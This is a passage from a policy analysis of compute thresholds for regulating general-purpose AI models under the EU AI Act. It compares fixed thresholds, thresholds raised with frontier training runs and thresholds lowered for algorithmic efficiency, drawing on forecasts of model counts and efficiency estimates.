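3. They assume that the largest model of the year takes between 5% and 50% of the training budget.
4. They divide the budget by model size, following past patterns. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest receive about 90% of it, and models in the next factor of ten about 9%.

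In 2023, for example, about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP went to models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough for two models at the top of the range or 24 at the bottom. The simulation fills each range with models of random size until the budget runs out. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with varying assumptions and obtained the following totals, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
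|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Each year adds more models than the year before, although the percentage growth slows. The median number of models above 10^25 FLOP almost doubles in 2025 but grows by about 40% in 2028.

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within the 90% intervals, but this support is weakened because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 is better evidence. It was close to Epoch AI's count of 24, though for that year they had fixed the size of the largest model to match the known data.

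The totals also differ from the number of models the AI Act covers. Some developers may never offer their models in the EU, and some video models may not count as general-purpose, which would make the number lower. But it could be higher, because the database includes only notable models and companies that modify existing models may also have duties under the Act.

Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI data to make their own forecast for 10^25, covering August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models, a factor of 80. Kumar and Manning also used Epoch AI's data, so much of the difference must come from the choice of method. A regulator could plan staffing for 51 to 119 models, but hardly for a range that extends to 2,007.

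Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicts that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, counting post-trained versions of the same model as one. This is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. The prediction falls to about 10 with slower investment and fewer leading developers, and rises to about 80 with faster investment and more developers. For 2030, the low, middle and high predictions are 61, 235 and 528 models. Epoch AI concludes that a law based on compute must either cope with many qualifying models or raise its threshold over time.

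Epoch AI's published list runs only to mid-2025 and contains 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI believes that another 22 are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule them out. Its *Data on AI Models* also reports that developers announced roughly two models above 10^25 FLOP a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would have reached about 67 by the end of November 2026, not far from Kumar and Manning's median of 77 for the end of the year.

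The list also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers disclose too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests. The developer's description of Inflection-2.5 implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but Epoch AI includes the model because it outperforms a predecessor that took 10^25. A developer with its own records can therefore tell much more easily than rivals, journalists or courts whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold.

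Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the EU's threshold but hardly more than the estimate for Grok-3. Developers may have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to identify larger runs, but they also have reasons not to attempt them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 processors when OpenAI had about 500,000. Such a run would have competed for processors with customers' requests and other research. If such limits persist, forecasts based on steady growth may overestimate how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, while many developers will still be able to reach 10^25 easily.

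### The overloaded regulator

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A new model trained with the same amount of compute today will fall into the EU's stricter tier, even though the largest known training run used more than 20 times as much. A fixed threshold covers more and more such models, many of which can do only what other models have done for years.

The Commission has few people to supervise them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times finding that the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, has about 40 people in its AI safety unit. Under Kumar and Manning's median estimates, there would be about two models for each member of staff at the end of 2026 and about four in 2028. The same people must also follow new research and investigate incidents, and spending time on ordinary models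 from small companies leaves them less time for new models from leading ones.

Critics of a fixed threshold also fear that if officials wait to raise it until governments and companies lose patience, they may have to make one large change in a hurry. On Kumar and Manning's medians, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 at the end of 2026 would remove about 50 of 77 models at once, and the Commission would have little experience from which to judge the effect. Smaller increases would let officials check after each one whether any dangerous models had left the tier.

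The 2026 Digital Omnibus is a partial example of legislation under such pressure. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that, despite the talk of simplification and competitiveness, the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave the EU more time. This supports the concern that hurried packages are badly designed. But Raposo objects that the omnibus changed too little, whereas critics of a fixed threshold fear a change that goes too far. The omnibus also did not change the compute threshold.

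One reply to the overload objection is to keep the threshold but lighten the duties for most models above it. Kumar and Manning mention combining this option with a larger regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly holds that obligations should be proportionate to risk and to what organisations can afford. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must already draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Within the stricter tier, the Commission could accept a brief risk assessment for a model that closely resembles older ones, but it could not exempt such models from the duty altogether without an amendment to the Act.

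The regulator also has less work than the number of models suggests, because providers carry out most of the duties themselves. The Commission must receive each notification, but it doesn't have to test every model. The objection is even weaker in California, where the main duty is to publish reports. Providers of older models can also ask to be exempted through rebuttal, though each request gives the Commission another decision to make.

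The Commission could also concentrate on the strongest models without changing the law. It might closely examine every model above 10^26 FLOP and look into the others only after an incident or complaint. On Kumar and Manning's median, about 24 models would be above that level at the end of 2026, so the caseload would be manageable. But the threshold used in practice would then be an internal priority, which officials could change without publishing a reason or asking Parliament and the Council. Companies could lobby for such a change, and outsiders would find it harder to observe than a delegated act.

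### What exactly stays fixed

Someone who wants a fixed threshold may want to keep constant the FLOP figure, the capability of models at the threshold, or the share of the market that the law covers. As technology changes, these goals require different FLOP figures.

Consider eight developers that each release one model a year. In the first year their models take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 × 10^24 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 covers the four largest. In the second year every developer uses four times as much compute, and better methods make each operation twice as effective. As a rough measure of capability, multiply a model's compute by the efficiency of its training methods. The law can then preserve only one of the three:

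| What stays constant | Threshold in year two | Models covered | Capability at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP figure | 10^25 | 6 of 8 | 2 times the original |
| Capability | 5 × 10^24 | 7 of 8 | Unchanged |
| Share of models | 4 × 10^25 | 4 of 8 | 8 times the original |

A threshold's FLOP figure, the capability it corresponds to and the share of models it covers would all stay constant only if neither budgets nor training methods changed. The arguments from predictability, lobbying and focal points apply to the FLOP figure, because it is the only one of the three that officials can hold constant without measuring anything. They must estimate how fast training methods are improving to hold capability constant, and count models, many of which have uncertain compute, to hold the share constant. Both tasks lead to regular revisions, which supporters of a fixed number hope to avoid.

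A fixed threshold in money acts like a rising compute threshold when computing gets cheaper. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used a training cost of $100 million alongside its compute threshold. If a dollar buys twice as many operations, the same $100 million corresponds to twice as much compute. Proposals to halt AI development also have to specify what stays fixed. *AI breakout time*, a forum post about how to enforce a pause, points out that a freeze at today's frontier could hold each company at its present level or let the others catch up with the leader. If the others were allowed to catch up, the highest capability level would stay the same, but more and more companies could reach it.

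## The case for raising the number with the frontier

Supporters of a rising threshold want the strictest duties to apply to the most advanced models, so they would raise the number as the largest training runs grow. Erben and colleagues make the most detailed case for this in their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre. They recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year.

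The editors at the Joint Research Centre present the study's recommendations as the opinion of the outside experts who wrote it, and the study does not represent the Commission's position. The experts add that not all of them agree with every claim.

Erben and colleagues prefer 10^26 because they expect 10^25 to cover too many models, including older ones they think probably pose no systemic risk. This is a judgement, since they write that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". They accept that 10^25 may be reasonable for a regulator who wants to cover more than the frontier.

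### The adjustment framework

Erben and colleagues observe that frontier training compute is growing faster than algorithms are improving, that a few well-funded organisations develop the frontier models, and that regulators can assess only a limited number of them. They conclude that the threshold should cover a chosen number of the models trained with the most compute and keep doing so until the next review, and that the regulator should plan for the resources this requires.

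To keep coverage stable between reviews, officials have to anticipate growth. Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP in January and doubles by July, and officials want to cover every model within a factor of ten of it. The right threshold is then 5 × 10^25 in January and 10^26 in July. The January figure would cover models 20 times smaller than the largest by July, while the July figure would at first miss models between a tenth and a fifth of the size of the largest. Erben and colleagues would allow for the coming growth when setting the threshold, and so accept narrower coverage at the start of each period.

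They also list three secondary objectives:

- Regulators should check the threshold against risk assessments of the models it covers. If these consistently find little risk, the threshold should rise.
- When capabilities spread to smaller models, regulators should rely on other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort.
- Regulators should consider the effect of any change on the market and on developers' plans.

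The framework favours upward revisions. Erben and colleagues treat repeated findings of low risk as a reason to raise the threshold, but they ask only for rigorous documentation in response to findings of significant risk.

Erben and colleagues admit two ways the approach could fail. In one, developers stop training larger models and instead improve existing ones through post-training (further training after the initial run) that uses little compute. Capabilities would then advance while total compute stayed almost the same. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because it would cover many more models without reliably identifying the best ones. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, but they report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Their broad compute count would include compute-heavy post-training, so the threshold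 is most vulnerable to methods that achieve large gains with little compute.

In the other, algorithms improve faster than training compute grows. Suppose a developer wants a model equivalent to one trained with twice last year's compute, and algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The new model needs only two thirds as much compute as last year's, so a threshold just below last year's frontier could miss it. Officials would have to lower the number, and perhaps exempt models developed before a certain date to avoid covering many older, weaker ones. Erben and colleagues consider this the more pressing danger. They add that measuring algorithmic efficiency at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive, so officials might notice the change late.

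### How fast frontier compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate is consistent with growth in spending and hardware performance. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar has recently risen about 1.49-fold a year, which together imply compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year.

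Suppose that the EU had tied its threshold to this trend when Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. With annual growth g, the threshold after t years would be:

threshold = 10^25 × g^t

| Annual growth | Growth over three years | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 64-fold | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 5-fold | 125-fold | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

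All these thresholds exceed the largest known training run, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold that followed the trend would cover no publicly known model. Kumar and Manning put the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The record has risen only tenfold in almost three years, or about 2.3-fold a year.

Developers may have completed larger runs without disclosing them, or growth may have slowed. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest run grew fivefold a year while the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply would have to double every year, which could not continue for long.

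Known training runs support the recommendation of 10^26 better than the trend does. In December 2023 the EU's threshold was a fifth of Gemini Ultra's compute, and 10^26 is a fifth of Grok 4's. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore restore its original ratio to the compute of the largest known model.

### Raising the number by review or by formula

Officials can raise a threshold at periodic reviews, or the law can contain a formula that raises it automatically. One formula that Erben and colleagues consider sets the threshold one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) below the largest known training run:

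threshold = largest known run ÷ 10

With Grok 4 as the largest training run, this gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the number that Erben and colleagues recommend and less than a tenth of what the growth trend implies. Raising the number with the frontier can therefore produce quite different thresholds, depending on how the law defines the frontier.

Kumar and Manning call thresholds of this kind "frontier-connected". In their example, a regulator notes the largest existing model and, for the next three months, applies extra duties to any new model that is within a factor of ten of it or larger. They forecast how many new models such thresholds would cover in each year from 2025 to 2028:

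| Distance from the largest model | Median forecasts per year | Range of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 | 6–8 | 2–17 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
| Within a factor of about 32 | 20–24 | 11–55 |

A fixed threshold would cover more new models every year, but these medians hardly change. The reason is that the total amount of compute cancels out. Kumar and Manning assume that models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90% of all training compute. Suppose that the largest model takes 16% of the total and that the average model in this group is 40% as large:

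number of models ≈ 0.90 ÷ (0.40 × 0.16) ≈ 14

The formula would cover the same number of models if every developer's budget grew tenfold, but that number would change if compute became more or less concentrated. If the largest model took 30% of total compute, the formula would cover only seven or eight models.

Even with a stable median, the number of models covered can vary from year to year. The number within a factor of ten of the largest model was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2030, Epoch AI forecasts 11 notable models in this range, but its scenarios run from 3 to 56. A regulator who wanted to cover 10 to 20 models every year would sometimes have to adjust the formula.

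A formula saves officials from defending a new number each time, but it is based only on the size of training runs. At a review, officials can consider other evidence. Erben and colleagues want them to examine how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have gained in capability and how far algorithms have improved. The expert body they favour could also call an early review if something unexpected happened. Heim and Koessler hold that even a threshold that moves automatically should remain open to amendment, because officials may learn more about which models are risky.

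Reviews twice a year would be hard to combine with the EU's procedure. If Parliament or the Council extended the period for objections to six months, a new threshold would take effect around the time of the next review. By then, frontier compute would have doubled if it had grown at its usual rate. A formula could avoid this delay, but Article 51(3) leaves open whether the Commission may replace a number with one.

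### Why supporters concentrate on the frontier

The main reason to raise the threshold with the frontier is that new dangers are likely to appear there first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. More developers can afford a model of a given performance, and every developer can get better performance for the same money. Smaller developers therefore gain capabilities the leaders already had, while the leaders reach new ones. If a dangerous capability requires high performance, the developers who spend the most on compute will probably encounter it first.

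Overseeing these developers gives governments some warning. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which society can prepare. For example, tests of a frontier model might show that it can find flaws in the software of power stations, and operators could then fix those flaws before cheaper models could find them. The warning is less useful if smaller developers catch up quickly. Pilz and colleagues note that this can happen when performance approaches a ceiling and further spending brings the leaders little.

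The shortage of assessors is another reason to raise the threshold with the frontier. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, about 32 new models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2026, but only about 15 would be within a factor of ten of the largest.

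Models excluded by a higher threshold remain as dangerous as before, even if regulators lack the staff to assess them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that when regulators raise a threshold to reduce costs, they accept more risk to society. The argument for raising it is stronger if a few thorough assessments prevent more harm than many superficial ones, which is plausible when the most advanced models are also the least understood.

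Supporters also argue that society adapts to older capabilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing the capability itself or how widely it has spread. The paper distinguishes three kinds of measure, using the example of criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt, for instance by keeping employees' contact details private. Defence makes it less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to recognise such emails, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

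Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools routinely. The adjustment was difficult, and the two recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

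### Models that leave the tier without becoming safer

Raising the threshold can move a model out of the strict tier even though the model has not changed and regulators once thought it needed oversight. Its provider then escapes the stricter duties without presenting the evidence a rebuttal would require.

Under the one-tenth formula, this can happen quickly. If a model took C operations and the largest run at the time took F, the model leaves the tier after t years, where g is the annual growth of the largest run:

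t = log(10 × C ÷ F) ÷ log(g)

| Model's size at release | 2.3-fold growth | 4-fold growth | 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the largest | 33 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| Half the largest | 23 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| A fifth of the largest | 10 months | 6 months | 5 months |

A model one-fifth the size of the largest could leave the tier within half a year, perhaps before many businesses had started using it. Officials could apply each new threshold only to new models and keep the old ones in the tier. But they would then treat two equally capable models differently because of their release dates, and the number of models to supervise would grow again.

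One reply is that the Commission can still designate dangerous models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite this power in answering Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds, to argue that regulators need not lower the number when smaller models come to pose systemic risks. But the Act's capability standard for designation also rises with the frontier, so the power works best for models with many users. Relying on it also shifts the work of identifying risky models from providers to the Commission. Suppose a higher threshold released 50 models and ten of them still needed oversight. The Commission would have to work out which ten and justify each decision, even though its small staff was a reason to raise the threshold.

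Another reply is that other laws are better suited to capabilities that have already spread. Toner argues that once a capability exists, the cost of reproducing it falls so fast that governments would have to monitor more and more people to contain it. Governments can instead intervene at later steps that an attacker cannot avoid. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and equipment as well as advice from a model, so governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Such a rule works whichever model the attacker used, even one whose developer ignores EU law.

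This reply depends on the other laws existing and working. Kapoor and Narayanan favour the approach but call the American government's record on building resilience underwhelming, because such work requires funding and cooperation among many agencies. The Commission could raise the compute threshold within months, while a new screening law might take years. In the meantime, neither set of rules would cover the danger adequately.

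### When the largest developer moves the threshold

A formula tied to the largest run also lets the leading developer change the rules for everyone else. Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a developer completes one of 5 × 10^27. The threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and every model between those figures leaves the tier, although the new run provides no evidence that these models are safe. The formula can also never lower the threshold, because the largest run to date can never become smaller.

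The leading developer can't exempt its newest model by raising the threshold, since the largest model is always above it. It is also unlikely to pay for an enormous training run just to shed some of its duties for older models. The threshold would more often rise as a side effect of competition, but the amount of oversight would still depend on how much the leading company chose to spend on training.

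Using several models instead of one makes the formula less sensitive to any single training run. Suppose the five largest runs took 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold is a tenth of their median, or 3 × 10^25. If a run of 5 × 10^27 joins the list and the smallest drops out, the median rises only from 3 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, and the threshold to 4 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest following the overall growth trend of frontier models. Either method limits the influence of a single company, but the threshold would still rise if all the leading developers scaled up together.

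### What evidence of adaptation would suffice

If adaptation is the reason for raising the threshold, officials need evidence that it has happened. A few years without a disaster would be weak evidence. If catastrophic attacks occur at random at a constant rate, n years without one rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 ÷ n a year. Two years without an attack are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 a year, and it would take about 30 years without one to rule out a rate above one per decade.

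Testing the defences themselves would give better evidence. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, implements it and measures whether it works. Before a model leaves the tier, officials could list the dangerous capabilities that justified its oversight and ask for measurements of the defences against each. For cyberattacks, independent testers could use the model against the systems it might threaten and compare the results with those from a year earlier.

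The tests should include the weakest targets. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended, so good results from large technology companies would not be enough. Testers should also give the model the best current tools and fine-tuning, because Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking.

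Even a measured improvement in defences may not offset the spread of a capability. A simple estimate is:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and each success causes €1 million in damage. The expected harm is €10 million a year. Later the capability becomes cheaper, and criminals make 400 attempts a year. Better defences have halved the chance of success to 5%, and faster recovery has cut the damage from each success to €800,000. Society has adapted, as Bernardi and colleagues define it, but the expected harm has risen to €16 million a year. Officials should therefore consider total harm as well as the quality of the defences.

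Officials should also estimate how much harm the strict duties still prevent. If anyone can download an equally capable model, requiring one provider to guard its model closely achieves little. This could justify a higher threshold even where society has not adapted, but officials should then say openly that they are raising it because overseeing the model no longer helps. Otherwise the public might think the danger had passed.

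It may be impossible to show in advance that societies can adapt to some dangers. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even defenders with better models could not keep up. Toner is less confident that societies can adapt to losing control of AI systems, since people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, whereas the one-tenth formula could stop covering even the largest model in under two years. Heim and Koessler generally expect thresholds to rise as knowledge improves, but they accept that a threshold below the frontier could be warranted if society adapts too slowly.

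## The case for lowering the number as algorithms improve

Supporters of a falling threshold want the law to keep covering every model above a set level of capability. If a capability was dangerous enough to regulate when reaching it took 10^25 FLOP, it is just as dangerous when reaching it takes a tenth as much. To give the same protection, the threshold has to fall as fast as the compute needed for that capability.

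In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, applies this reasoning to an international ban on large training runs and concludes that the threshold "must be lowered" once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. A mistake would be hard to undo, because a developer would struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy of such a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls better algorithms the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

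In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They describe both 2025 models as near the frontier of the time, yet neither took more than about half the EU's threshold. GPT-4, a weaker model from 2023, exceeded the threshold.

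### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a given performance falls by half. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the standard historical source, estimates a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The paper uses results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predict the next token in standard texts. It fits these results with a scaling law in which each parameter and each training token counts for more every year as methods improve.

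A halving time of eight months means the compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly fall of roughly two- to sixfold, about the same as the interval around the eight-month estimate.

The estimate covers only pre-training, and Ho and colleagues warn against extrapolating it. It implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but they never observed a gain that large between actual models. They also found no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern technique.

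More recent studies measure practical abilities instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and related it to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the effect of more compute, and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family use the same methods at different sizes. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by:

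e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold reduction, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold one. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year. It uses the length of tasks that models can complete, which also reflects improvements made after pre-training. However, its estimate of the effect of compute is based on only two model families.

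### Fast and slow estimates

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the fastest estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it, which is the rate a falling threshold would have to track. This "catch-up" progress can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because developers can train small models on the output of large ones.

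MIRI estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores, it drew a line through the models that had reached the score with record-low compute. The median reduction in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. But the results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, and some lines were based on only two or three models.

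In comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one high score to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

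The slowest estimate comes from an experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that the compute needed for a given score fell 1.57-fold a year. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, and Patel and Han expect some innovations to matter more at larger scales.

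In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the published estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability is falling. Its best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. One of its examples compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's newer gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute to train but scores much better on a test of general knowledge. That improvement implies a reduction of two- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but considers a rate of several-fold a year likely, because different methods support it.

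### Gains that depend on scale

Each of these annual rates gives a single efficiency figure for all developers. But some innovations save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that reduces the compute needed twofold at 10^15 FLOP but 1,000-fold at 10^25.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than half. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which they compared with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reads their results as showing that the transformer had a 6.3-fold advantage at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

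By extrapolating from experiments to the larger compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is bold because it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, as Epoch AI notes.

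If these findings hold, developers with large budgets have gained more from new methods than small developers. A rate of progress measured on large models would then overstate how quickly a small company can reach dangerous capabilities on its own.

The findings also make it risky to project the historical rate forward from 2023. A leading developer who trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 already had the transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot further reduce the compute needed to match that model's capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary transformers. If this twofold gain were the only one since 2023, the EU's threshold would need to fall only once, to 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

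But the study leaves out innovations after 2023 and includes no tests of improvements in data. The models of 2025 suggest that these gains were large. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored higher on MIRI's chosen index than Grok-3, which had taken more than 100 times as much compute seven months earlier. Part of such an advantage can come from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

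### How far the number would fall

If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every h months, a threshold that starts at T0 should have this value after t months:

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t ÷ h)

Suppose the EU had applied this formula from December 2023, when legislators agreed on the AI Act. With a halving time of eight months, the 36 months to December 2026 contain 4.5 halvings:

10^25 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 10^25 ÷ 22.6 ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

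Other published rates give very different thresholds:

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Halving time | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 18 months | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
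| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10^22 FLOP |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3 months | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of more than 50,000. The last two rows are the least credible, because they depend on an unusually fast period continuing and on very small training runs benefiting as much as large ones. But even the 2024 study's own interval for the halving time gives a wide range of thresholds, from 3.9 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

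A legislature that wrote one of these rates into law could therefore be badly wrong. If it halved the threshold every eight months but the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the threshold would be 44 times too high after three years, and many models with the original capability would fall below it. If the compute needed fell only 1.57-fold a year, the threshold would be about six times too low. Regular estimates of the compute needed would limit such errors better than a permanent formula, although they would give officials more decisions to make.

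Lowering the number also has a practical limit. In the sixfold row and every row below it, the threshold for the stricter tier would be below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models, so the two tiers would largely merge.

Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible if a single consumer processor can train a catastrophically dangerous model. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year at its full rated speed. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, lowered to keep pace with algorithmic progress, would reach that level in about six and a half years if the compute needed halves every eight months, and in three years at Epoch AI's best guess of the rate of progress.

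### Why efficiency alone does not set the pace

Heim and Koessler accept that lowering a threshold in step with gains in efficiency would keep it tied to the same level of capability. They doubt that the law should always do this, because the same capability can become less dangerous as society adapts, or prove as useful to defenders as to attackers. They conclude that the number may need to fall more slowly than efficiency improves, but not faster.

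Their argument is easier to follow if capability is expressed as the compute it would have required when the law was adopted:

threshold = tolerable capability ÷ algorithmic efficiency

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If the tolerable level of capability stays constant, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. If better defences double the tolerable level every year, the threshold should fall only to 3 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period. If the tolerable level triples every year, the threshold should stay the same, and if it grows any faster, the threshold should rise.

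The upper limit on how fast the threshold must fall holds only if the tolerable level does not fall. If attackers became so numerous or skilled that the tolerable level halved every year, the threshold would have to fall sixfold a year, rather than the threefold that efficiency gains alone require.

Heim and Koessler recommend that officials review a threshold at least every couple of months to decide whether to update it, and more often if efficiency or hardware improves faster. They also criticise Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which mentions algorithmic improvements as grounds for revision but leaves out better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society that affect the risk. The Commission therefore has a more explicit reason to consider efficiency than to consider whether defences have improved.

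### Small developers and old models

A lower threshold brings in developers with much smaller budgets. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $50 million, one of 4.4 × 10^23 costs $2.2 million and one of 10^22 costs $50,000. Many start-ups and universities could afford the $50,000 run but would struggle to pay for the safety evaluations and cybersecurity that the AI Act requires in its stricter tier.

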